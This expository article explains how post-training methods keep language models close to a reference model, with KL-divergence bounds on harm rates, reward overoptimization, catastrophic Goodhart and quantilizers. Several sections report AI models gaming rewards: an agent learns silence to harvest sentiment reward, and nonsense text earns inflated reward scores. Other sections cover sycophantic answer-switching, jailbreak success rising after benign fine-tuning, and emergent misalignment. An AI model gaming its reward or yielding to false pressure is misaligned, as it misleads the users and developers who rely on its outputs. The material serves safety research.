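# What keeps a language model close to its reference model in each post-training method

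## What post-training changes and what the reference model is

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Post-training is the work developers do afterward to turn that model into an assistant that follows instructions, works through problems and declines some requests. It usually runs in stages, each starting from the model the previous stage produced. For example, in *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) took the pretrained Llama 3.1 models through supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimization, then reinforcement learning on checkable answers, and released the models from each stage.

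Accounts of these methods often say that the trained model stays close to the model it started from. This is useful because the starting model already has the knowledge and fluency that developers want to keep, and has often been trained to refuse dangerous requests. But the methods keep the model close in quite different ways, and some use a training objective that doesn't refer to the starting model at all.

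### The model as a policy

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Given the prompt and the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response. Researchers therefore call the model a policy, reinforcement learning's term for a rule that gives each available action a probability. In *Large Language Model Post-Training*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat the prompt plus the text so far as the state, the next token as the action, and the finished response as the trajectory.

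Post-training changes the policy by changing the model's weights. The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt add up to one, so raising the probability of one response lowers the total probability of the others. The model uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update made for one prompt also shifts the response probabilities for other prompts, including ones nobody considered.

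Zhao and colleagues sort the methods by where the training responses come from. On-policy training uses responses that the current model has just written. Off-policy training uses responses from anywhere else, such as human writers, another model or a stored dataset.

### What each method does to the policy

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of good responses to a set of prompts, token by token. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes this step for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations, assembled some 13,000 training prompts and made 16 passes over the data. This training is off-policy, and its loss depends only on the demonstrations and the current model.

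In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses instead of writing them. InstructGPT's labelers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. The team used these rankings to train a reward model, a separate network that predicts human preference as a single score. The policy then wrote responses to customers' prompts, the reward model scored them, and the proximal policy optimization (PPO) algorithm shifted probability toward the responses that scored well. The reward also included a penalty for departing from the SFT model.

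When a computer can check whether an answer is correct, training doesn't need a reward model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which Lambert and colleagues named, the policy receives a reward only when a program confirms that its response is correct. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes an unusually simple case, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, in which the developers skipped SFT and applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model. The training was on-policy, as in RLHF. The policy generated 16 answers to each question, and training favored those that scored above the group's average. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

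Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed as a simpler route to the goal of RLHF, needs neither a separate reward model nor any sampling during training. Its data are prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response. For each response it computes a log-ratio, the logarithm of the response's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under a fixed reference model. The loss for one pair is

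−log σ( β × [log-ratio of preferred response − log-ratio of rejected response] ),

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the coefficient β scales the margin. The loss falls as the preferred response gains on the rejected one relative to where the reference had them. In its usual form DPO is off-policy, since the dataset stays fixed while the model changes.

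Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher. In the simplest version, the teacher writes responses and SFT trains the student on them. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the responses, and training pulls its next-token probabilities toward the teacher's at every position. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also describes a version with several teachers, in which a routing function picks the specialist for each question's subject. Distillation moves the student toward the teacher, and a student close to the teacher is also close to its own starting point only if the teacher was near that starting point to begin with.

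### Measuring distance between policies

The usual measure of how far apart two policies are is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions P and Q over possible responses y,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · log [ P(y) / Q(y) ].

KL divergence is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. It is zero when the distributions P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. It is not strictly a distance, because swapping P and Q can change its value. Reverse KL averages over the outputs of the model being trained, while forward KL averages over those of the fixed model.

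Suppose a prompt has only two possible replies, one in English and one in French. The reference model replies in English 99% of the time, and the trained model splits evenly between the two. The reverse KL is 0.5·log(0.5/0.99) + 0.5·log(0.5/0.01), or about 1.61 nats. The forward KL is 0.99·log(0.99/0.5) + 0.01·log(0.01/0.5), or about 0.64 nats. If instead the reference splits evenly and the trained model replies in English 99% of the time, reverse KL is 0.64 and forward KL is 1.61. So reverse KL is large when the model often does something the reference rarely did, and forward KL is large when the model rarely does something the reference did often. If the trained model in the second case never replied in French, forward KL would be infinite, while reverse KL would be only 0.69. *ARMOR* (2026) likewise observes that reverse KL, the standard penalty in reinforcement learning, does not penalize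 the policy for abandoning good responses that the reference could give.

Lambert shows in *Regularization*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, that minimizing the SFT loss is the same as minimizing a forward KL. The fixed distribution in that divergence is the training data, not the starting model, so SFT brings the model closer to its examples and may move it away from where it started.

A response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so its log-ratio is the sum of the token log-ratios. The KL divergence for whole responses is therefore, as *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) puts it, "the expected sum of token-level KLs". The expectation depends on which model generates the text before each token. For distillation, *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) shows that reverse KL sums the token terms along text the student generates, while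 forward KL sums them along text the teacher generates. Because responses run to hundreds of tokens, even small differences per token add up. A gap averaging 0.01 nats per token comes to 5 nats over 500 tokens, which makes a typical response from the trained model roughly 150 times as probable under that model as under the reference. A KL figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it is per token or per response.

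### Which model is the reference

The pretrained model is the model that pretraining produces. The starting model is the model that the current training stage begins from. The reference model is the fixed model from which a method measures distance. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes it as typically a frozen snapshot from after SFT and before any reinforcement learning. All three can be the same model, but often they are not.

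| Training run | Pretrained model | Starting model | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, SFT stage | GPT-3 | GPT-3 | None in the loss |
| InstructGPT, reinforcement-learning stage | GPT-3 | SFT model | SFT model |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | DeepSeek-V3-Base | DeepSeek-V3-Base | Latest policy, renewed every 400 steps |

InstructGPT's reinforcement-learning stage penalized the policy for moving away from the SFT model, which had itself moved away from GPT-3 during 16 passes over the demonstrations. No term measured the policy's distance from GPT-3. DPO normally uses the SFT model as its reference too, but when that model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues train a substitute on the preferred responses alone. The reference is then only an estimate of the model that produced the data.

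DeepSeek-R1-Zero departs further from the usual setup by replacing its reference model every 400 steps during a 10,400-step run. For most of the run, the KL penalty therefore measured how far the policy had moved since the last replacement, so the policy could move far from its starting point while staying close to each successive reference. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) gives a reason to replace the reference deliberately. As training goes on, the KL term can come to dominate the loss and shrink the updates, and resetting the reference to a recent copy of the policy lets improvement resume.

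### Closeness preserves faults as well

A model that stays close to its reference keeps the reference's behavior, good or bad. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested the open model OLMo 3 7B at successive stages of post-training. They asked it 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions, all of which it answered correctly, then objected with prompts such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake" and counted how often it switched to a wrong answer. It switched 12% of the time after SFT and 32% of the time after DPO. The last stage, reinforcement learning on checkable answers, left the rate about the same. On this behavior, the final model stayed close to the DPO model that the last stage started from. If it had stayed close to the SFT model instead, the rate would have been nearer 12%.

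*Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows that the optimal policy under a KL penalty keeps the reference's odds between any two responses with equal expected reward, whatever the value of β. If the reference is three times as likely to flatter as to answer plainly, and both responses have the same expected reward, the optimal policy is also three times as likely to flatter. Small transformers trained on artificial data matched this prediction closely at β of 0.04 and above. Without the penalty, reinforcement learning in most of the paper's artificial settings collapsed each group of equally rewarded answers onto a single one. Measurements taken at the end of each stage cannot show whether this effect of the penalty is why OLMo's rate held steady.

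### Four kinds of drift

Drift is any change in behavior the developers did not intend. Four kinds recur in the literature, and you cannot tell from a low score on one test which has occurred.

Forgotten capabilities are skills that the model performs worse after training than before. InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues call this drop an "alignment tax". They greatly reduced it by mixing updates on pretraining text into the reinforcement learning.

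Fine-tuning can make a model comply with harmful requests that it used to decline. The model may have forgotten nothing, and its scores on ordinary tasks may even have gone up. This can happen when the training data is harmless. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that two aligned models lost a substantial amount of safety after fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, though less than they lost with harmful data. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that, in models that take audio as input, fine-tuning on selected harmless recordings raised the success rate of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, from single digits to as high as 87%.

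Overoptimization happens when training optimizes an imperfect proxy for quality. The reward keeps rising while the model's responses get worse on the task it is being trained on. Lambert lists symptoms such as repeated text, sudden changes of language, and mathematical reasoning that reads smoothly but ends in a wildly wrong answer. DeepSeek's developers encountered this problem with rewards based on human preference, and used those rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage.

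Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of flawed examples. For instance, fine-tuning on code with undisclosed security holes has produced models that give hostile or dangerous answers to questions unrelated to programming. Unlike a model that has only stopped refusing harmful requests, an emergently misaligned model may give harmful answers to innocent questions.

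### What holds the model in place

Lambert divides regularization, meaning anything that restrains training, into explicit tools that developers add to the objective and an implicit restraint that comes with on-policy training. A narrower definition is more useful for discussing closeness to the reference. An explicit limit is a term or threshold that restrains training based on a measured distance from the reference. An implicit limit is any other feature of training that keeps the model near its starting point, such as few steps, small steps or familiar data. The pretraining text in InstructGPT's updates is an implicit limit by this definition, even though developers added it deliberately, because it pulls the policy toward a body of text without measuring how far the policy has moved.

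Some developers now train without an explicit KL penalty. Lambert's *Lecture 10*, a 2026 lecture from a course on post-training, gives examples including GLM-5, whose developers removed the penalty to speed up improvement, and the recent Kimi models, whose recipes have no reference policy at all. If such models stay near their starting points, something other than a penalty keeps them there. Even when a penalty is present, it may not be what keeps the model close. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 and a reference that kept moving, and its policy might have ended up in much the same place without the penalty.

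The question to ask of every method is therefore a practical one: what would a developer have to change to let the model move further? It might be

- a penalty in the objective,
- the form of the loss,
- the source of the samples,
- the size and number of the training steps,
- the training examples,
- the teacher, in distillation.

Several of these can hold the model at once, and then loosening one of them may hardly move it.

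## What a limit on distance would guarantee

Suppose one of these limits worked perfectly, so that the trained model's KL divergence from the reference never exceeded a number the developer chose. Information theory gives the exact maximum harm rate this would allow, and for a limit of a few nats that rate is high.

### From distance to the probability of harm

Fix one prompt and sort every possible response into harmful or harmless. Let q be the reference's probability of a harmful response, and p the trained model's. The data-processing inequality states that merging outcomes into groups cannot increase the KL divergence between two distributions. It follows from the chain rule for KL divergence, a textbook result that *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) restates. The divergence over whole responses equals the divergence between the two harmful/harmless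 splits plus the average divergence among responses within each group. The within-group part cannot be negative, so for reverse KL

p · log(p/q) + (1 − p) · log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)] ≤ KL(trained ‖ reference).

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) uses this formula to calculate how far a model must move to reach a given accuracy on a mathematics problem. Here the distance is given and p is the unknown, so the formula gives a maximum harm rate. A proof sketch in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) shows that a model can reach this maximum. It does so by multiplying the probability of every harmful response by the same factor and shrinking that of every harmless response by another, which leaves the within-group part at zero.

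If the reference gives a harmful response once in 10,000 tries, the ceilings are as follows.

| Limit (nats per response) | Highest harm rate under a reverse KL limit | Highest harm rate under a forward KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.38% | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 9.6% |
| 1 | 16% | 63% |
| 5 | 62% | 99.3% |
| 9.21 | 100% | 99.99% |

A reverse KL limit of 0.1 nat lets the harm rate rise about 225-fold. A limit of 5 nats, the total in the earlier 500-token example, allows harm in most responses. A limit of log(10,000), or about 9.21 nats, allows any harm rate, including 100%.

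Forward KL gives a weaker guarantee at small distances because it averages over the reference's outputs, and the reference hardly ever produces harmful ones. Even if the reference never produced a harmful output, a forward KL of 0.1 nat would allow the trained model a harm rate of up to 1 − e^(−0.1), or 9.5%. If the reverse KL is finite, the trained model cannot produce any response that is impossible for the reference.

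Some safety proofs use a looser bound. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) relies on Pinsker's inequality, which limits how far p can exceed q to at most the square root of half the KL divergence. At 0.1 nat, this allows an increase of 22 percentage points, roughly ten times the exact figure, because the inequality doesn't account for how rare the event was to begin with.

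All of these figures are upper bounds, and the actual values may be lower. A model that moved five nats from its reference by learning to format its answers as lists may be no more harmful than before. The bound matters when the reward happens to favor something harmful, because training then pushes the model toward it.

### Averaging over prompts

The calculation so far is for a single prompt, but KL figures from training are usually averages over many prompts. An average of 0.1 nat could mean no change on 99% of prompts and 10 nats on the remaining 1%. Ten nats is more than enough for certainty in the table, so the model could do harm every time on those prompts.

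A limit on the average distance still limits the overall harm rate. Applied to prompts and responses together, the same inequality keeps that rate below 2.3%, as long as the reference's overall rate is 1 in 10,000 and the mix of prompts stays the same. This protects a user drawn at random, but it doesn't protect against a user who sends only prompts from the vulnerable 1%.

The reference's own failures probably cluster too, which weakens the guarantee further. If all its harmful responses come from that same 1% of prompts, its harm rate there is already 1 in 100. A model that always responds harmfully to those prompts can then be as little as log(100), or 4.6 nats, from the reference on them, which averages to 0.046 nats over all prompts.

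### When the reward has extreme errors

A harm rate counts all harmful responses alike. To bound the average of a quantity f that can vary in size, such as reward or damage, theorists use the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, which *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Learners* (2026) gives in this form for any λ > 0:

average of f under the trained model ≤ (1/λ) · { KL(trained ‖ reference) + log[ average of exp(λf) under the reference ] }.

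The right-hand side is useful only if the average of exp(λf) is finite. It is infinite for every λ when f has a heavy upper tail, meaning the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the reward has a heavy tail under the reference model, no inequality can bound the average reward using KL divergence alone, because some policies have arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference. To construct such policies, they choose a high threshold t and raise the probability of a reward above t to c/t, for some constant c. This adds roughly c or more to the average reward.

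Suppose the reference model's chance of getting a reward above t is 1/t³, and a new policy raises that chance to 10/t for one chosen value of t. If t is 1,000, the new policy gets a reward above 1,000 in 1% of its responses, and its KL divergence from the reference is about 0.15 nats. If t is a million, it gets a reward above a million in 0.001% of its responses, and the divergence is only about 0.0003 nats. The average reward rises by more than 10 in both cases. With a light-tailed reward, the divergence doesn't shrink toward zero as t grows. For example, if the reference's chance of exceeding t is e^(−t), raising it to 10/t produces a divergence of about 10 nats however high t is.

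To show how this could lead to bad outcomes, Kwa and colleagues treat the reward as true utility plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed and the utility is not, a policy very near the reference can earn arbitrarily high reward without being any more useful than the reference. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

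Evidence from Kwa and colleagues suggests that real reward models do not have heavy-tailed errors. They scored 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha and found that the scores were roughly normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would gain only about 0.03 in reward, at a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the reference model. But the search covered a tiny part of the space of possible sequences. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites TOMPA, a newer attack that searches token sequences directly and finds nonsensical text with abnormally high rewards.

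The theorem also establishes only that such policies exist. Training might never produce one, and Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL divergence are more likely to grow together. The problem cannot arise when the reward is bounded, as the pass-or-fail rewards of RLVR are. But bounding a reward can also cause harm. In their example, a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards has no incentive to avoid huge losses.

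Light-tailed error does not make the penalty safe either. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of utility, and utility has no upper bound, then utility can grow without limit as the penalty loosens. The independence assumption is doubtful, though. In one of their examples, the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of utility, but it varies only among mediocre responses, so selecting for very high reward selects mediocre responses. They suspect that such dependence explains why researchers have measured overoptimization with reward models whose scores look light-tailed.

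The theorem is most worrying for safety when f measures damage instead of reward. A small KL divergence limits how often the model departs from the reference's behavior, but not how much damage the rare departures do. If damage is heavy-tailed, average damage can be enormous even at a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats.

Zhang and colleagues reply by changing the measure of distance. Rényi divergence of order α, for α above 1, is

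log( average of (trained probability / reference probability)^(α−1) under the trained model ) / (α − 1).

The Rényi divergence of order α approaches KL as α approaches 1, and it gives large probability ratios more weight as α grows. At order 2, it is closely related to the chi-squared divergence that some preference losses use. The policy with a threshold of 1,000 then has a divergence of about 11.5 nats, compared with 0.15 under KL. Raising the threshold to a million increases the order-2 divergence to 18.4 nats, so more extreme bets now count as farther from the reference. Zhang and colleagues prove that a Rényi limit keeps the reward gain finite for a family of heavy-tailed rewards, but that family excludes power laws like the one in this example.

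They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on rewards they had stretched to make the tails heavy. Under a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model that was not used in training rose and then collapsed. Under Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, it mostly rose and then leveled off. But the penalty coefficient was 1 throughout, and Rényi divergence at these orders is never smaller than KL, so some of the added stability may come from a stronger penalty rather than from the choice of divergence.

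### When the reference is only an imitation

Pretraining and SFT produce a reference by imitating what people wrote. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model close to an imitation of trusted people is not necessarily close to the people themselves, because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality. Suppose that a trusted person never takes some action and the imitator takes it 5% of the time. The forward KL from person to imitator, which imitation training reduces, is only 0.05 nats. A trained model that copies the imitator exactly is at distance zero from it, but the model's reverse KL from the person is infinite.

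The main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that considers every computable explanation of the person's behavior and gives more weight to shorter ones. For each explanation, there is another that predicts the same behavior until some event first happens, then predicts a switch to pursuing reward. Both fit any data from before the event equally well, so the imitator must give the second at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first, where Δ is the number of extra bits needed to describe the event, the reward and the switch. A trained model that makes this switch therefore has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most about Δ bits. If 30 bits are enough for the description, that limit is about 21 nats in total, however long the model runs after the switch.

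More data from trusted people does little to increase the KL needed for the switch. It includes more of the simplest events, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't happened yet grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. A very tight limit on total KL would help. With a budget of 0.1 nat, the model could make a switch that needs 30 bits of KL no more than about 0.7% of the time.

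Nobody can build the idealized imitator, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. The argument also predicts a catastrophe only if the trained model is capable enough to find the reward-maximizing behavior, and that behavior is both simple to describe and bad. They tested part of the argument with the open model Mixtral-8x7B as both imitator and reference. An agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation and earned reward when the student's replies had positive sentiment. The agent's architecture enforced a hard limit on total KL over each 256-token episode instead of penalizing it.

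With a KL limit of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing back, and each empty reply counted as neutral and earned half a point. The first few silences used most of the 20 nats. After that, the reference itself predicted more silence, so continuing added almost no KL. With a limit of 10 nats, the agent did the same less reliably. GPT-3.5-turbo, acting as judge, preferred the reference's transcripts to the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time. When the researchers lengthened the episodes without raising the limit, the share of empty replies stayed the same or rose, so KL per token was a poor measure of how much the behavior had changed.

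The agent's behavior was poor but harmless, and the result comes from only six trained agents (the team discarded a seventh as undertrained). The simplicity of silence also did not come from maximizing reward, so that premise remains untested. The experiment does support the claim that a model can stay within a modest limit and still switch permanently to a behavior that its reference would rarely begin but readily continues. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations (22,000 is about e^10) has a teacher who repeatedly meets a student's remarks with silence. If they are right, the agent was more than 10 nats from human behavior while staying within 10 nats of the reference model.

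Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator as a remedy. It gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any still-plausible explanation of the trusted person's behavior, and it asks a person for help with the remaining probability. If the true explanation is among the plausible ones, a limit on KL divergence from this imitator is at least as strict as the same limit on divergence from the trusted person. Cohen and colleagues have no practical way to compute the imitator.

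*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) applies a related idea to models that already exist. The algorithm draws a response from one of several models and tends to reject it if the lowest probabilities the models assign to it are small. After a set number of rejections, it declines to answer. This limits risk even if no one knows which models are safe, as long as enough of them are.

### Capping the ratio

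Jessica Taylor's quantilizer limits the ratio of probabilities directly. It takes a base distribution over actions, such as those a person might take, ranks the actions by expected utility, and picks at random from the top fraction q. Here q is a fraction, no longer a harm rate. The important property, which Carey (2019) restates in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, is that no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution.

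If every action is at most ten times as likely as under the base distribution, then so is any group of actions, and the average of any cost that is never negative is at most ten times as high. *New paper* (2015), a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, states that relying on a quantilizer that picks from the top 10% costs at most ten times as much as relying on the base distribution. This bound holds however severe the harm, even if the costs are heavy-tailed, provided that the base distribution's average cost is finite.

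A cap on the probability ratio gives a much stronger guarantee than a KL limit at the same distance. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a reverse KL of log(10), or 2.3 nats, from its base distribution. If the base does harm once in 10,000 tries, the quantilizer does harm at most once in 1,000. A reverse KL limit of 2.3 nats alone would allow a harm rate of up to about 32%. The cap applies to every response, while KL averages the log-ratio over the trained model's outputs. A model can therefore stay within a KL limit despite a huge ratio on a few responses, if it hardly changes on the rest.

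Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) find the same difference in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, where the unwanted event is copying a protected work. If the ratio is capped, their bound holds for every event without further assumptions. If KL is limited instead, they must also assume that the log-ratio rarely strays far from its average, and their bound grows by the probability of it straying that far.

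A cap on the ratio has to apply to whole responses because the ratios for individual tokens multiply. With a cap of 1.01 per token, the ratio for a 500-token response could still reach about 145. Ratios also compound over repeated decisions, and MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

The guarantee also depends entirely on the base distribution. Carey shows that the quantilizer's guarantee is the best available when an action's hidden harms can be arbitrarily large but its hidden benefits are bounded. If the benefits can also be arbitrarily large, they can mask the harms in the average, and only pure imitation keeps a guarantee. In his experiments on three simulated control tasks, quantilizers beat agents trained to maximize a flawed reward on all three. They clearly beat plain imitation on only one, which was not the task where the theory gave them a guarantee.

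### What a guarantee needs

A guarantee requires a known upper limit on the trained model's distance from a specified reference model, over a specified set of inputs. The limit must apply to whole responses and state the direction in which the distance is measured. A cap on the ratio of the two models' probabilities gives a much stronger guarantee than a limit on the average log ratio. Neither a coefficient in a loss function nor a small learning rate sets such a limit by itself.

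A limit on distance can guarantee safety only if the reference model is fixed and we know how often it produces harmful responses. DeepSeek-R1-Zero does not meet the first condition, because its reference model changes during training. To be 95% confident that the harm rate for even a single prompt is below 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 sampled responses, none of them harmful. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search through the tree of possible continuations that adds up the probabilities of the harmful responses it finds. This sum is a lower bound on the harm rate, but a safety guarantee needs an upper bound, which requires counting every unexplored branch as harmful.

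*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that meets all three conditions. It starts from a safe policy, one whose risk is already acceptable, and clips the new policy wherever its probability exceeds a multiple of the safe policy's. Using data from the safe policy, the method raises the multiple step by step and stops before the estimated risk, with a margin for error, passes the level the user set. In a test on a small language model that proposed sequences for a synthetic design problem, more than 80% of proposals soon broke the problem's constraints without the control, while the rate stayed near the chosen level with it.

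The theorem assumes exact weights for the old data, but in practice the weights are approximate. The guarantee also holds only on average over prompts, and only while the mix of prompts stays the same. The method therefore needs to be recalibrated when users start asking for different things, and people trying to get around a model's refusals change the mix on purpose.

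## The explicit penalty in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning usually penalizes distance from the reference model rather than capping it. The training objective is the reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference. The policy can still move any distance if the extra reward exceeds the penalty, so how far it moves depends on the size of the rewards as well as on β.

### The objective and its solution

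For each prompt, training searches for the policy π that maximizes

(average reward under π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π_ref is the reference model and the divergence is reverse KL. Write r(y) for the reward of a response y. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, restates the classical solution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z,

where Z is the average of exp(r/β) under the reference and makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why this is the best policy, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives r(y) = β · log[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β · log Z. Substituting this into the objective cancels the reference and leaves β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). Only the second term depends on π, and the objective is highest when that divergence is zero, at π = π*.

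The ideal result is therefore the reference model with each response reweighted by exp(reward/β). This reweighting can make a rare response common very quickly. Suppose the reference model gives response A a probability of 0.70, B 0.29 and C 0.01, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 3, but C's true reward is 0.

| β | A | B | C | KL from reference (nats) | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
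| Reference model | 70% | 29% | 1% | 0 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 57% | 39% | 4% | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 41% | 47% | 12% | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 31% | 59% | 2.21 | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 4.61 | 0.00 |

Lowering β at first moves probability from A to B, and true reward rises. Once β falls below about 0.84, probability moves from B to C and true reward drops, which is a small example of overoptimization. The right β also depends on the size of the error. If the reward model had scored C at 5 instead of 3, C would make up half of all responses at β = 1.

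With pass-or-fail rewards of 1 and 0, the optimal policy's odds of passing are exp(1/β) times the reference's. At β = 0.05 that factor is about 485 million, so if the reference passes once in a million tries, the optimal policy passes 99.8% of the time. A penalty of this size hardly limits how often the optimal policy passes. It mostly keeps the relative probabilities of the passing answers the same as in the reference. Real training normally stops well short of this optimum, so the formula describes the policy that would maximize the objective, which may differ greatly from the one a given run produces.

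### Estimating the penalty

Computing the KL divergence exactly would mean summing over every possible response, so training estimates it from responses the policy has just written. The simplest estimator, K1, is the log-ratio of the sampled text. It averages to the right value but is noisy, and it can be negative for a single sample. In the β = 1 row above, sampling A gives −0.52, B gives 0.48 and C gives 2.48, for an average of 0.30. The K3 estimator adds a correction that averages to zero:

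K3 = π_ref/π − 1 + log(π/π_ref).

It gives 0.16, 0.10 and 1.56 for the same three responses. The average is still 0.30, but no value is negative and the spread is smaller.

Developers also choose whether to subtract the estimate from the reward or add it to the loss and differentiate it directly. *REBEL* (2024) describes summarization experiments that subtract 0.05 times the log-ratio of the whole response from the reward model's score, and it lists the same coefficient for its PPO baseline. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the group-averaging variant of PPO used to train DeepSeek-R1, adds the K3 estimate to the loss.

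The choice matters because an estimator can have the right average but the wrong gradient. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) worked out the gradient for each combination in *A Comedy of Estimators*, then trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with each one.

| Estimator and place | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
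| K1 in the loss | Zero | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | That of a forward KL for each token | Stable |

With K1 in the loss, the penalty has no effect on average. The derivative of the log-ratio equals the derivative of log π, which averages to zero over the policy's own samples because probabilities add up to one. The penalty therefore adds only noise to the gradient, and Llama became unstable at three of the four values of β tested. A developer could set a large β and not notice that the penalty isn't working, because the KL in the logs can still look reasonable.

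GRPO's version, K3 in the loss, trains stably but doesn't optimize the objective above, so the formula for π* describes it only loosely. It also performed worse than K1 in the reward. At β = 0.05, Qwen's average scores with K1 in the reward were 6% higher, in relative terms, on mathematics and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. Llama's were 16% and 4% higher. All four gradients become biased when the training responses come from an older copy of the policy, as they do in many large runs.

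### Fixed and adjustable coefficients

A developer can choose a target KL from the reference model and let a controller adjust β to reach it, instead of fixing β. Lambert's 2026 lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* describes the controller used in the first work to apply RLHF to language models. The controller computes the relative error (measured KL − target)/target, clips it to between −0.2 and 0.2, and multiplies β by 1 + 0.1 × the clipped error, so β rises when the measured KL is above the target and falls when it is below it. Runs with different random seeds ended up at about the same KL, which made them easier to compare.

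A controller comes closer than a fixed β to the kind of limit a guarantee needs, because the developer sets a target distance. But it controls only the average distance over prompts, and it raises β only after the policy has passed the target. Since β can change by at most 2% per update, doubling it takes at least 35 updates. Most developers have since gone back to a small fixed β or no penalty. A rewrite of TRL, a widely used training library, removed its controller, and the open-instruct library applies a fixed β of 0.05 in the loss.

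### Clipping limits each update

PPO and GRPO also restrain the policy by clipping, which doesn't use the reference model. Training collects a batch of responses from the current policy, then usually makes several updates on that batch. For each token, the algorithm computes the ratio of its probability under the updated policy to its probability under the policy that generated the batch. With the common clipping setting of 0.2, the objective stops increasing once a good token's ratio rises above 1.2 or a bad token's ratio falls below 0.8. Beyond those points the token's gradient is zero, so clipping doesn't move the policy back toward the one that generated the batch.

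Each new batch restarts the comparison from the latest policy, so a token with a probability of 1% could reach 50% in 22 batches without its ratio exceeding 1.2. If a run makes only one update per batch, the ratio is 1 when the gradient is computed and clipping has no effect. Clipping and the KL penalty are separate settings. For example, the PPO baseline in *REBEL* uses both a clip ratio of 0.2 and a KL coefficient of 0.05.

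Recent recipes for agents, models that carry out long tasks with tools, also limit a third distance, between the copy of the model being trained and the copy generating text. Tasks can take minutes, so the two copies run at the same time. The generating copy is often several updates old, and its software computes slightly different probabilities even from identical weights. The technical report *GLM-5* (2026) describes dropping any token whose probabilities under the training and generating software differ by more than a factor of two. Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *TMAX*, an open recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, similarly ignore tokens on which the two copies diverge too much. Zhang measures the KL penalty against the generating copy, which removes the need for a separate reference model.

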